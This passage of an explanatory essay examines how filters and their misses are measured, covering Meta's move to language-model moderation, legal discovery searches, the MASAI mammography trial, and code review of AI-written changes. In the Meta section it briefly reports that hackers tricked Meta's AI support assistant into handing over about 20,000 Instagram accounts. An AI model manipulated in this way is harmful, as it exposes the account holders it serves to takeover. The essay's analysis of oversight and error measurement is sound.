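People outside the company can't find out how it makes decisions. A user whose post disappears often can't tell whether a person or a machine removed it, and researchers can't inspect the shared database of terrorist material. When Facebook announced that database in 2016, it said that software would not remove matches automatically. After the Christchurch attack, it emerged that software had blocked hundreds of thousands of uploads because of such matches. Facebook might have had good reasons to change its practice, but there was no public debate about the change.

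Machine filtering can also be unfair. Any classifier for offensive speech depends on somebody's idea of what is offensive, and its errors can fall on particular groups. After Google's sister company Jigsaw released a tool called Perspective in 2017, users found that it scored the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as 3% toxic. Current language models handle context far better, but even a classifier that never misapplied its definition of offensive speech would treat people unequally if the definition did. A filter for violent extremism can also misclassify evidence of war crimes as propaganda. In 2017 YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria.

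Gorwa and colleagues' most developed argument is that automation makes political decisions look technical. Facebook said it found 99.6% of the terrorist propaganda it removed before anyone reported it, but its figures covered only Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Whether a Kurdish or Kashmiri separatist group counts as terrorist is a political question, which a high detection rate does not settle. Gorwa and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which now work so well that hardly anyone asks who decided which messages are unwanted. They worry that the same could happen to decisions about speech, and that a perfectly accurate system would be the most effective at hiding the political disagreement behind those decisions.

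That worry has not yet come true, at least in the United States, where moderation became a major political issue. The largest company to reduce its automated enforcement did so amid loud accusations of censorship.

### Meta narrows its filters

In January 2025 Meta said it had been removing too much content, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. It said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and focus automatic detection on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user's report before acting. It also said it would raise the threshold for removal by requiring much higher confidence before taking down a post. The announcement came shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Blackwell describes "free expression" as a guise for the changes.

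Enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform can reduce its mistakes by judging posts better or by removing fewer. In late 2025 Meta still estimated that about one removal in ten worldwide was a mistake. If the share of mistaken removals fell from 15% to 10%, removals would have to fall by more than 60% for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%. The American and worldwide figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that removing fewer posts accounted for much of the improvement.

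The higher threshold should then be judged by how much harmful material it lets through. Meta publishes a measure called prevalence, which estimates how often people view posts that break a rule and is fairly close to a discard sample. It reported that prevalence stayed the same for most kinds of violation in 2025. This is evidence that the change did less damage than critics feared, and few organisations in the earlier cases published anything comparable.

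Prevalence is an imperfect measure of misses because it counts views, so a threat that only its target sees barely affects it. It also depends on the people who label the sample. In late 2025 the figures for nudity, violence and bullying rose on Facebook, and Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. A model that measures misses may overlook the same violations as the model that filtered the posts, so the figures will be less reliable unless people keep checking a sample independently.

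In late 2025, Meta began publishing worldwide figures for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers label a sample of removed posts. Sometimes two people judge the same post and a third breaks ties. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

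An average across all removals can hide frequent mistakes in a small category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million spam posts, 92% of them correctly, and 10 million posts for incitement, only 60% of them correctly. Its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta calculates precision for each kind of violation internally, and outsiders could learn much more about how it treats political speech if it published those numbers.

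### Language models take over the queue

Until recently, people reviewed the posts between the two thresholds, but Meta is now changing this. In March 2026 the company said it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Accenture is one of the firms that supply moderators and that the new tools are built on large language models.

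*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from June that AI was already handling half of Meta's review tasks and that the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. The headline refers to staff, but the target is a share of tasks, so Meta could meet it without dismissing 90% of its moderators. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says the target applies to specific content formats. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta is sending requests for human review to language models instead, so a post that one machine is unsure about may go to a second machine.

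Meta justifies this step mainly on grounds of quality. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Unlike the FBI's linguists, a language model can switch between languages as demand changes.

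If those results hold across other kinds of post, keeping people in the review queue on principle would lead to more wrongful removals and more missed harm. Language models have also reduced misses in ordinary use. Meta credits them with lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% of views to about 0.07% between late 2025 and mid-2026. But the published tests cover areas such as scams, impersonation and solicitation, where people mostly agree on what counts as a violation. There are no comparable results for political speech or satire.

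Meta is now transferring work that people were already doing, so volume did not force this step as it forced the first. The company says it will switch only where AI has consistently outperformed its current methods, and in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) it promises to compare the AI with its most experienced reviewers. It has not published the test sets or the error rates it requires. Meta may also want to save money, since it is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, though the change could both improve accuracy and lower costs.

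Machines can also make errors on a large scale. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for a short time. Separately, Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human support staff fall for such tricks too, but one person would be unlikely to repeat the mistake that many times before anyone noticed.

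### Europe's rule on appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate the removal of posts. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. When a platform restricts a post, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. Its transparency reports must also include estimates of how accurate its automated tools are.

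Platforms send these explanations to a public database, labelling each decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023, and counted 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms, or about 3.5 million a day. They also found many inconsistencies, most of all in the entries from X, formerly Twitter, so the labels are unreliable for comparing companies. The right label isn't always obvious. For example, when software removes a copy of an image that a moderator banned last year, it is automatically applying a human judgment. Because the database lists only restrictions, it doesn't cover harmful posts that filters left up.

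The act's strongest protection concerns appeals. Users can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Meta has made a narrower promise worldwide, that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It has not said the same about appeals over individual posts.

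The European rule still allows a machine to recommend an outcome and a person to approve it, which protects users very little if the person has automation bias. The rule also depends on somebody complaining. If users appealed as rarely as YouTube's did in spring 2020, even careful human review of every appeal would leave 97% of removals as the platform first decided them.

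## Legal discovery and breast screening, two fields that tested their filters

Meta publishes estimates of its filters' mistakes, but outsiders cannot repeat its tests. In two other fields, researchers have measured what people and machines miss and described their methods in enough detail for others to criticise. One is legal discovery, the duty to hand over relevant documents to the other side in a lawsuit. The other is breast screening, in which doctors look for early cancers in X-rays of women who mostly have no symptoms.

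### Lawyers who believed they had found 75%

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's documents on particular subjects. Federal rules treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but they also require courts to limit requests that would cost more than they are worth. A company therefore has to search thoroughly, but it doesn't necessarily have to read every document it has.

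*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well one legal team searched its documents. The team was defending a company in a large lawsuit. It had nearly 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM system that could find any word or combination of words. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. The paralegals kept revising each search until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

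Blair and Maron then took random samples of documents that the searches had not retrieved and gave them to the lawyers without revealing where they came from. Across the 40 requests they scored, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. True recall was probably even lower, because they sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents, and the searches may have missed others elsewhere.

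The main problem was that people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but only its critics tended to call it that. People who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and others mentioned "what happened last week". Blair and Maron searched the files for one technical subject, "trap correction", and found it under four other names, including "wire warp" and "air truck". They ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching.

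The size of the collection made this worse. Many single-word searches returned over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added words until the list was short enough to read, much as GCHQ combines criteria. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a searcher thinks of a given word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. A search for that word finds 49% of the relevant documents, but a search that requires five such words finds less than 3%.

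The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because they saw only the documents the searches retrieved, and about four-fifths of those were relevant.

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist whose earlier tests of text searching had produced better results, disagreed about the cause. He argued that the searchers could have found more by broadening their searches or using the system's ranking, if they had accepted more irrelevant documents (Salton, 1986). Blair and Maron thought it unfair to blame the users, and compared the system to a combination lock whose maker leaves the customer to work out the combination. Salton may have been right that better searches were possible, but the lawyers thought the existing ones had worked, so they had no reason to ask for more.

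### A discard sample for the same search

The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A much cheaper test could have shown the lawyers that something was wrong. Suppose that 600 of the 40,000 documents, or 1.5%, are relevant to a request. (For most of the real requests, it was less than 2%.) With the study's average recall and precision, a search produces this:

| | Relevant | Not relevant |
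|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 120 | 32 |
| Left behind | 480 | 39,368 |

A lawyer now reads a random 1,000 of the 39,848 documents the search left behind and finds 12 that are relevant. This elusion rate of 1.2% means the search missed an estimated 480 relevant documents, four times as many as it found, even though almost 99% of what it left behind was irrelevant. The estimated recall is 120 out of 600, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 33%.

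That is imprecise, but it rules out 75%. If the search had found 75% of the relevant documents, it would have missed only 40, and the sample would probably have contained one of them.

Blair and Maron decided against sampling the whole collection because relevant documents were so rare. A small sample can still expose a very bad search, but it is harder to confirm that a search is good. If a search had found 450 of the 600 relevant documents, a sample of 1,000 would include about four of the 150 it missed, and that result would be consistent with recall anywhere from about 53% to 91%.

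The result also depends on how people read the sample. Lawyers who know they are reading discards may expect to find nothing, so it is better to hide the documents' origin, as Blair and Maron did. The lawyers should also consider how important the 12 documents are, because one vital document could matter more than hundreds of marginal ones.

### Ranking documents from lawyers' examples

Later systems addressed the vocabulary problem by learning from examples. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns to tell them apart and scores the rest. The lawyers then read the highest-scoring documents, and the software learns from those decisions too. They stop when few of the documents they are reading turn out to be relevant. They don't have to guess that a witness wrote "unfortunate situation", because the software can learn the phrase from documents they have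 already marked. Lawyers call this predictive coding, and use the broader term technology-assisted review for any method in which people read a fraction of the documents and software helps decide the rest.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared such methods with having people read everything. It used results from a 2009 exercise at TREC, an annual US government event for testing search technology. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Organisers wrote a fictional legal complaint and seven requests for documents on subjects including shredding and fantasy football.

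Grossman and Cormack studied five results, four from the University of Waterloo and one from H5, a search company. H5 wrote large numbers of very specific searches. The Waterloo team first found and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each, and used them to train a program originally developed to catch spam. The team then read about 50,000 more, mostly in order of the program's score, at three seconds each. It spent 118 hours in total on its four requests.

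For comparison, law students and professional reviewers judged samples of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used these judgments to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Teams could appeal any of the reviewers' judgments, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. The corrected judgments served as the answer key for scoring both the teams and the reviewers.

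| Average of five requests | Technology-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection that people read | 1.9% | 100% (estimated from samples) |

The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The technology-assisted teams found far more relevant documents on two requests and about as many on the other three. The safest conclusion is that they found at least as many overall, with about a fiftieth of the reading.

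The low base rate reduced the human reviewers' precision, just as it does for machines. On one request, the published figures imply that the law students wrongly marked only about 4% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. But because only about 3 documents in 1,000 were relevant, just 5% of the documents they marked were correct.

The reviewers also missed obviously relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged 65% of the rejections to be plain mistakes and 4% to be debatable. In one of the rejected documents, an employee wrote about "shredding 'till 11am".

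The study has several weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because those seemed most likely to beat manual review, and the Waterloo entry was Cormack's own. The study therefore shows what good teams can do, but is weak evidence about an average law firm with an average product. They also helped run TREC's legal exercises. Only the teams could appeal judgments, and they had no reason to challenge the ones they agreed with. Grossman and Cormack reply that the reviewers had advantages too, including more detailed instructions and samples with a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection.

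The organisers' official report, which covers more teams, concluded that several participants between 2008 and 2011 had achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure, according to eDiscovery Daily Blog.

Lawyers disagree about relevance, which limits what anyone can measure. In one study that Grossman and Cormack discuss, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant. One team's recall was 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, but 49% when measured against the documents the company had originally handed over. A recall figure in this field therefore means little unless the reader knows whose judgment counted as correct.

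### The court ruling in Da Silva Moore

American lawyers were reluctant to rely on predictive coding until a court accepted it in a discrimination lawsuit that five women brought against the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary. The plaintiffs alleged a "glass ceiling" that kept women in entry-level jobs, according to Proskauer's *Court Endorses Use of Predictive Coding for ESI Discovery* (2012).

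On 24 February 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck, who had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article, ruled in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* that the defendants could use computer-assisted review. He called it "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases", but said that lawyers must design a suitable process with "appropriate quality control testing" (Peck, 2012). District Judge Andrew Carter upheld the orders that April over the plaintiffs' objections (*District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*).

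Judge Peck compared the method with what lawyers were already doing. He found that keyword searches and manual review were, in some cases, costly and "not very effective", according to Orrick's *Federal Court Approves for First Time Computer-Assisted Document Review* (2012). This comparison is fairer than one with a perfect reviewer, as the example of Blair and Maron's lawyers shows.

Lawyers delegated document review to machines because of its cost as well as its volume. At 22 seconds a document, reading the whole Enron collection for one request would take about 5,100 hours, or a month's work for 30 people. A large company could pay for that, but many lawsuits are not worth the expense, and the rules allow courts to consider cost.

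Some lawyers now use large language models to review documents. They can write instructions that describe what counts as relevant, test them on documents that people have already judged, and revise them before running the model on the rest. The older tests still work, because a discard sample does not depend on how the system made its decisions. But if lawyers keep revising the instructions until the model does well on one sample, the score on that sample will overstate the model's accuracy. The final test needs documents that nobody used while writing the instructions, and people should judge them without seeing the model's answers.

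### Two radiologists for every scan

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, because the second may notice a cancer that the first missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The benefit is small for twice the reading, but a missed cancer can be fatal.

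Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this easily. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that the workload will rise because recent guidelines also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. Health authorities therefore partly control how many mammograms need reading, by deciding whom to invite and how often. They also influence the number of radiologists, although training takes years.

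Every scan in the Swedish programme was still being read twice when researchers there began MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. They wanted to know whether AI could safely replace some of the second readings.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, radiologists read the scans in the usual way, without AI. In the other, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

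The developers had calibrated the system to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also offered marks on suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to turn on only after reading the scan without them. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

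At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the software discarded none. Its only jobs were to decide which scans needed a second reader and to help radiologists notice suspicious spots.

The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. Radiologists normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the rate in the AI group fell to 3. When they checked after 80,000 women had joined, that rate was 6.1.

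Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results for all the women. A year later, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The counts of interval cancers below follow from the published rates:

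| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Recall (doctors call it sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the other group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it for the first 80,000 women. At 50 scans an hour, reading the AI group's scans would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months less than reading the other group's.

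The radiologists called back only 39% of the women whose scans the software put in the highest-risk category, so they were not simply approving its suggestions.

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, though some headlines suggest it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard.

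MASAI did not test leaving low-scoring scans unread, so its safety results do not apply to that approach. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one in every 5,000 scans. If nobody had read those scans, the software would have filtered out three-quarters of the women, and the workload would have fallen by about 80% instead of 44%. Screening would have missed at least six of the 244 cancers it detected.

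### Overdiagnosis and other objections

The most serious objection is that some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and other treatment. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So without AI, most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found in those two years. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, and others perhaps never. The recall figures cannot distinguish these possibilities, because finding a harmless cancer raises recall as much as finding a dangerous one.

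The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and the other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not. The lowest grade of the most common in situ cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. The AI group also had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the other group. But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

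In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel says the results suggest a real benefit. That seems the more likely interpretation, but later screenings will provide better evidence. If AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers when the same women are next screened.

The results might also differ in other populations. The trial used one hospital's radiologists, most of them very experienced, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI system. The Swedish programme calls back few women by international standards. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Screening found invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in fewer women in the AI group (31 compared with 40), but a difference that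 small could easily be due to chance.

Results elsewhere are mostly favourable, but the studies are hard to combine. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, though the study did not assign women at random. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports that a British trial found AI could increase detection by 10.4%.

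*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with Swedish and Korean trials and estimates that screening with AI detects 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. It advises against using that estimate because the trials tested different uses of AI. In the Korean programme, for example, only one radiologist reads each scan, so AI might help that radiologist but cannot replace a second reading.

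Radiologists may also behave differently once AI is routine. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could encourage them to rely on it too much. The trial's radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to and were still getting used to the system, so the trial cannot show how carefully they would check low-risk scans after ten years of using it.

### What made the tests possible

Both fields had an agreed standard of truth, but breast screening had the better one. When radiologists called a woman back, a pathologist could examine tissue and determine whether she had cancer. Lawyers have no such test for relevance, so TREC made a senior lawyer's decisions final. Those decisions are enough to compare two methods if everyone agrees beforehand to accept them, but a different lawyer could produce different scores.

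The researchers could also go back to what the filter or the reviewers had passed over. Blair and Maron could sample the missed documents because the company still had them. In Sweden, a cancer registry let researchers trace later diagnoses among women whom radiologists had cleared. An organisation that deletes rejected material immediately, as GCHQ does with most of the traffic it filters, cannot do this. It could set aside a small random sample before the filter runs, but even that would mean keeping and reading some innocent people's private messages.

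In both fields, someone besides the filter's owner had a reason to care about what it missed. In a lawsuit, the opposing party wants the missing documents and can ask a judge to intervene, and Peck made testing a condition of using the filter. MASAI needed approval from Sweden's ethics authority, and its researchers had to judge it by outcomes they had chosen in advance. Outside scrutiny still depends on access to the evidence. Plaintiffs who receive only the documents a search retrieved can't notice its misses any better than Blair and Maron's lawyers could.

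A dangerous breast cancer that radiologists miss usually grows until a doctor finds it, so the trial could use interval cancers to measure failures without having anyone reread the scans. In legal discovery, a missed document may never be found, so it is more important to check samples of the discarded documents.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, however. MASAI needed about 100,000 participants because interval cancers occur in fewer than 2 per 1,000 women. The final results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined, and they apply to the software version that the hospital used in 2021 and 2022. The researchers stored the mammograms so that they can run newer versions on the same scans and compare the scores with the women's outcomes. This is much faster than a new trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

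## Code review when AI writes much of the code

In code review, somewhat as in the double reading of mammograms, a second skilled person checks the work of the first. Software teams adopted it when people wrote all the code and could usually read a change faster than they could write one. An AI agent can now produce a change in minutes that a reviewer may need an hour to understand.

### What a reviewer adds

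Code review is meant to find defects, but it also spreads knowledge of the code, so that more than one person can repair it, and gives a second person some responsibility for the result. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers at Microsoft mainly expected reviews to catch defects, but that reviews did less of this than expected and more to share knowledge and suggest better solutions. A team that stops reading its code may therefore lose shared knowledge and better solutions, which a count of missed bugs would not measure.

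A developer usually works in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, then opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. A colleague comments, may ask for changes, and approves the pull request. The change then joins the main branch, the shared version the team builds its product from.

Machines did part of code review long before language models. When someone updates a branch, a continuous integration system builds the program and runs tests on it. Other tools flag bad formatting, suspicious patterns and known security holes. People judged what these tools could not, such as whether the change solved the right problem and whether the tests checked anything important.

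A lot of code never had a reviewer, though. Ash's *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests* covers 802,979 merged pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Authors merged 71% of them without a second person. Of those over 1,000 lines, 90% had no approval, comment or request for changes, up from 83% in 2024. Many of these authors were working alone, so the figures are a poor guide to what companies do.

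### More activity, but few extra merges

CircleCI, which sells continuous integration systems, has one of the largest datasets on how much code teams produce. Its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed 28.7 million workflows, or automated runs that build and test code, from September 2025 and found that average daily runs had risen by 59% in a year. That figure covers all branches, and a few very active organisations have a large effect on it. The busiest ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly 13% of the total, and the ten busiest together ran more than a quarter.

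Most teams changed much less:

| Change in daily runs over a year | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | +4.3% | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Team at the 90th percentile | +47.2% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| Team at the 95th percentile | +96.8% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI attributes the median team's decline in automated runs on the main branch to difficulty reviewing, validating and promoting AI-generated changes. But it did not directly measure how long people spent reading code. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, objects that a run is not a delivered feature, and that activity on feature branches means little until the code reaches the main branch. An agent that tries five versions of a fix can trigger five runs, even if a reviewer reads only the final version.

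Failed builds could also explain part of the decline. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years, and a broken main branch holds up the changes behind it. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found a modest recovery. The success rate had risen to 76.7%, and median main-branch activity was level with a year earlier, while feature-branch activity was up 7.7%. The company still calls validation the industry's biggest bottleneck, though it sells a product to relieve that bottleneck.

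### Longer queues for review

Faros, a company that sells software for analysing engineering work, has data on review itself. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
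| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% |
| Average length of a comment | +22.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |

Merges increased in both number and size, and multiplying the first two rows suggests that each developer merged about 76% more changed lines. Developers review one another's work, so unless a team hires, the same people have to read all of those lines.

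Time in review includes the time a pull request sits untouched, so a median 5.4 times as long does not mean that reviewers read for 5.4 times as long. It does mean longer queues. By Little's law, the average number of items in a steady queue equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends there. With 16% more merges and three times the average review time, a team would have about three and a half times as many pull requests under review on average.

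Reviewers also left more and longer comments, amounting to about 53% more text per pull request, but pull requests were 51% larger, so the amount of commentary per line hardly changed. Some of it came from AI reviewers, which Faros describes as more verbose than people. By early 2026 they were reviewing 25% of pull requests, up from none in the company's previous dataset. People therefore probably wrote less about each line than before, much as ICLR reviewers shortened their reviews while still covering every paper.

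Faros concludes that AI is lowering the quality of code. But bugs per pull request rose less than pull request size did, which implies about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. That doesn't help users much, since bugs per developer rose by 54%, but it suggests that much of the problem is the amount of new code. Faros says it plans to examine whether the effect persists after adjusting for size.

The report's most alarming number, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, needs more caution. Incidents are failures in software that people are using, and the monthly count rose by only 57.9%. Both figures could be true of the same teams only if those teams were merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before. More likely, a few teams that began with hardly any incidents pulled up the average. Faros also compared different periods, so anything else that changed over those two years, such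 as staff cuts or a new product, could have affected the results.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, struggled to measure the effect of AI tools because the most enthusiastic users would no longer work without them.

### What "31% more without review" means

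The 31.3% increase in unreviewed merges is a relative change, and Faros does not give the starting level, so most pull requests could still be getting some review. Suppose 10% of a team's pull requests originally had no review. If the figure refers to the share of pull requests merged without review, the new share is about 13%. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges per developer, the new share is only about 11%, because developers also merged more pull requests overall.

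Faros says in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* that it thinks reviewers could not keep up, and that it does not believe teams deliberately bypassed review. Developers may have experienced it that way, but code-hosting services let a team block every merge that lacks an approval. Where unreviewed code gets through, somebody has left that rule off or allowed exceptions. A team that enforced the rule would still have more code than its reviewers could read, but the excess would wait in a backlog instead of being merged unread.

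### Where "98% more, 91% longer" comes from

Articles about AI and programming often repeat that developers merge 98% more pull requests while review takes 91% longer. Faros's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that these figures come from its previous report, which analysed more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams as of June 2025. Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026) wrongly credits them to LinearB, another analytics company.

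The same study found that these developers completed 21% more tasks and that their average pull request was 154% larger. If the study's averages can be combined, the developers merged about five times as many changed lines to complete about a fifth more tasks. Either AI was producing a lot of unnecessary code, or the averages should not be combined this way because they were calculated from different groups of teams.

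Merges increased by only 16.2% in Faros's 2026 report, far less than the 98% in its earlier report. Faros suspects that the review bottleneck is now holding merges back, but it warns that the two reports cover different companies and cannot establish a trend.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani finds the evidence persuasive because organisations with competing commercial interests keep reaching similar results. Their agreement carries some weight, but competitors can still share an interest in convincing customers that reviewing and testing are in trouble, since they sell products that address the problem. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its exact size.

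### Pull requests written by agents

Under 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data came from agents that wrote and submitted the code without a person initiating it. Most of the evidence therefore concerns developers who use AI and submit the code themselves. Public repositories provide better evidence on agent-authored pull requests.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents worked faster than people, but projects accepted their changes less often. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

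LinearB found a similar gap in 2026. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of those people write unaided. The merge rate alone is not enough to explain the gap. Reviewers may be rejecting bad code, which would mean that review is working, or they may be leaving pull requests unread. Developers may also be abandoning experiments that took almost no effort to start.

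Amplifying's *Coding Agents* tracks who reviewed merged agent pull requests in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, a filter that excludes many hobby projects. In a month ending in early June 2026, 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. In the month to mid-August, the share was 54.5% of 268. If both samples were random, the true increase would be between about 1 and 19 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that the share rose, though the size of the rise is uncertain.

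The person who gave the agent its task may have read some of those changes before merging them, and GitHub would have no record of that. But the median pull request from OpenAI's Codex merged after 11 minutes, and the median from Devin, another coding agent, merged after 17, which is enough time to read a small fix but not much else.

### Smaller changes and routing by risk

Faros recommends limiting the size of the changes agents may submit. A reviewer can hold a 200-line change in mind, and can undo it easily if it fails. But splitting a 1,000-line change into five doesn't reduce the number of lines to review, and it creates five waits for review instead of one. The limit helps most if it discourages agents from editing files the task doesn't require.

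The company also advises against requiring human review of all code, because it expects the volume to make such a rule unworkable. People would review security-sensitive code, high-stakes systems and services that customers use directly. AI could review the rest, and every change would get some review before merging.

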